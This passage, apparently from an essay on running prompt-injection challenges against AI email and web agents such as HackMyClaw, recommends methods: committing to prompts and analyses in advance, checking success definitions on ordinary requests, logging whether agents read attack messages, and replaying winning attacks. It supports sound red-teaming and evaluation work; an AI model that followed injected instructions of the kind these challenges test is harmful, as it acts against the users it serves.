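If publishing the prompt would spoil the challenge, the organiser can publish its hash beforehand and the prompt itself afterwards. Bounite and Iklassov recommend a similar commitment to the planned analysis, so that testers can't choose the most flattering comparison after seeing the results. The organiser also needs to try the definition of success on ordinary requests before the challenge opens. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which models failed on 31% to 52% of supposedly harmful prompts without a jailbreak, partly because some of the prompts weren't harmful. The fourth level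 of the APort Vault had a similar problem, because it counted permitted payments as wins.

The log should record whether the model read each message, so analysts can set unread ones aside. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, classifies a trial as inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning.

Anyone should be able to download at least one of the models, so that other researchers can still rerun the attacks when the hosted models are no longer available. The organiser should also replay every winning attack about 20 times before the model changes. If ten of the replays succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for that attack's success rate would be about 27% to 73%, which is wide but enough to rule out a fluke.

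Most of these steps require little beyond some planning. The main expense is running the extra models, but this would be manageable for a challenge the size of HackMyClaw. At its average of about 8 cents per email, sending all 6,000 emails to two more agents would cost about $1,000, the same as the prize.
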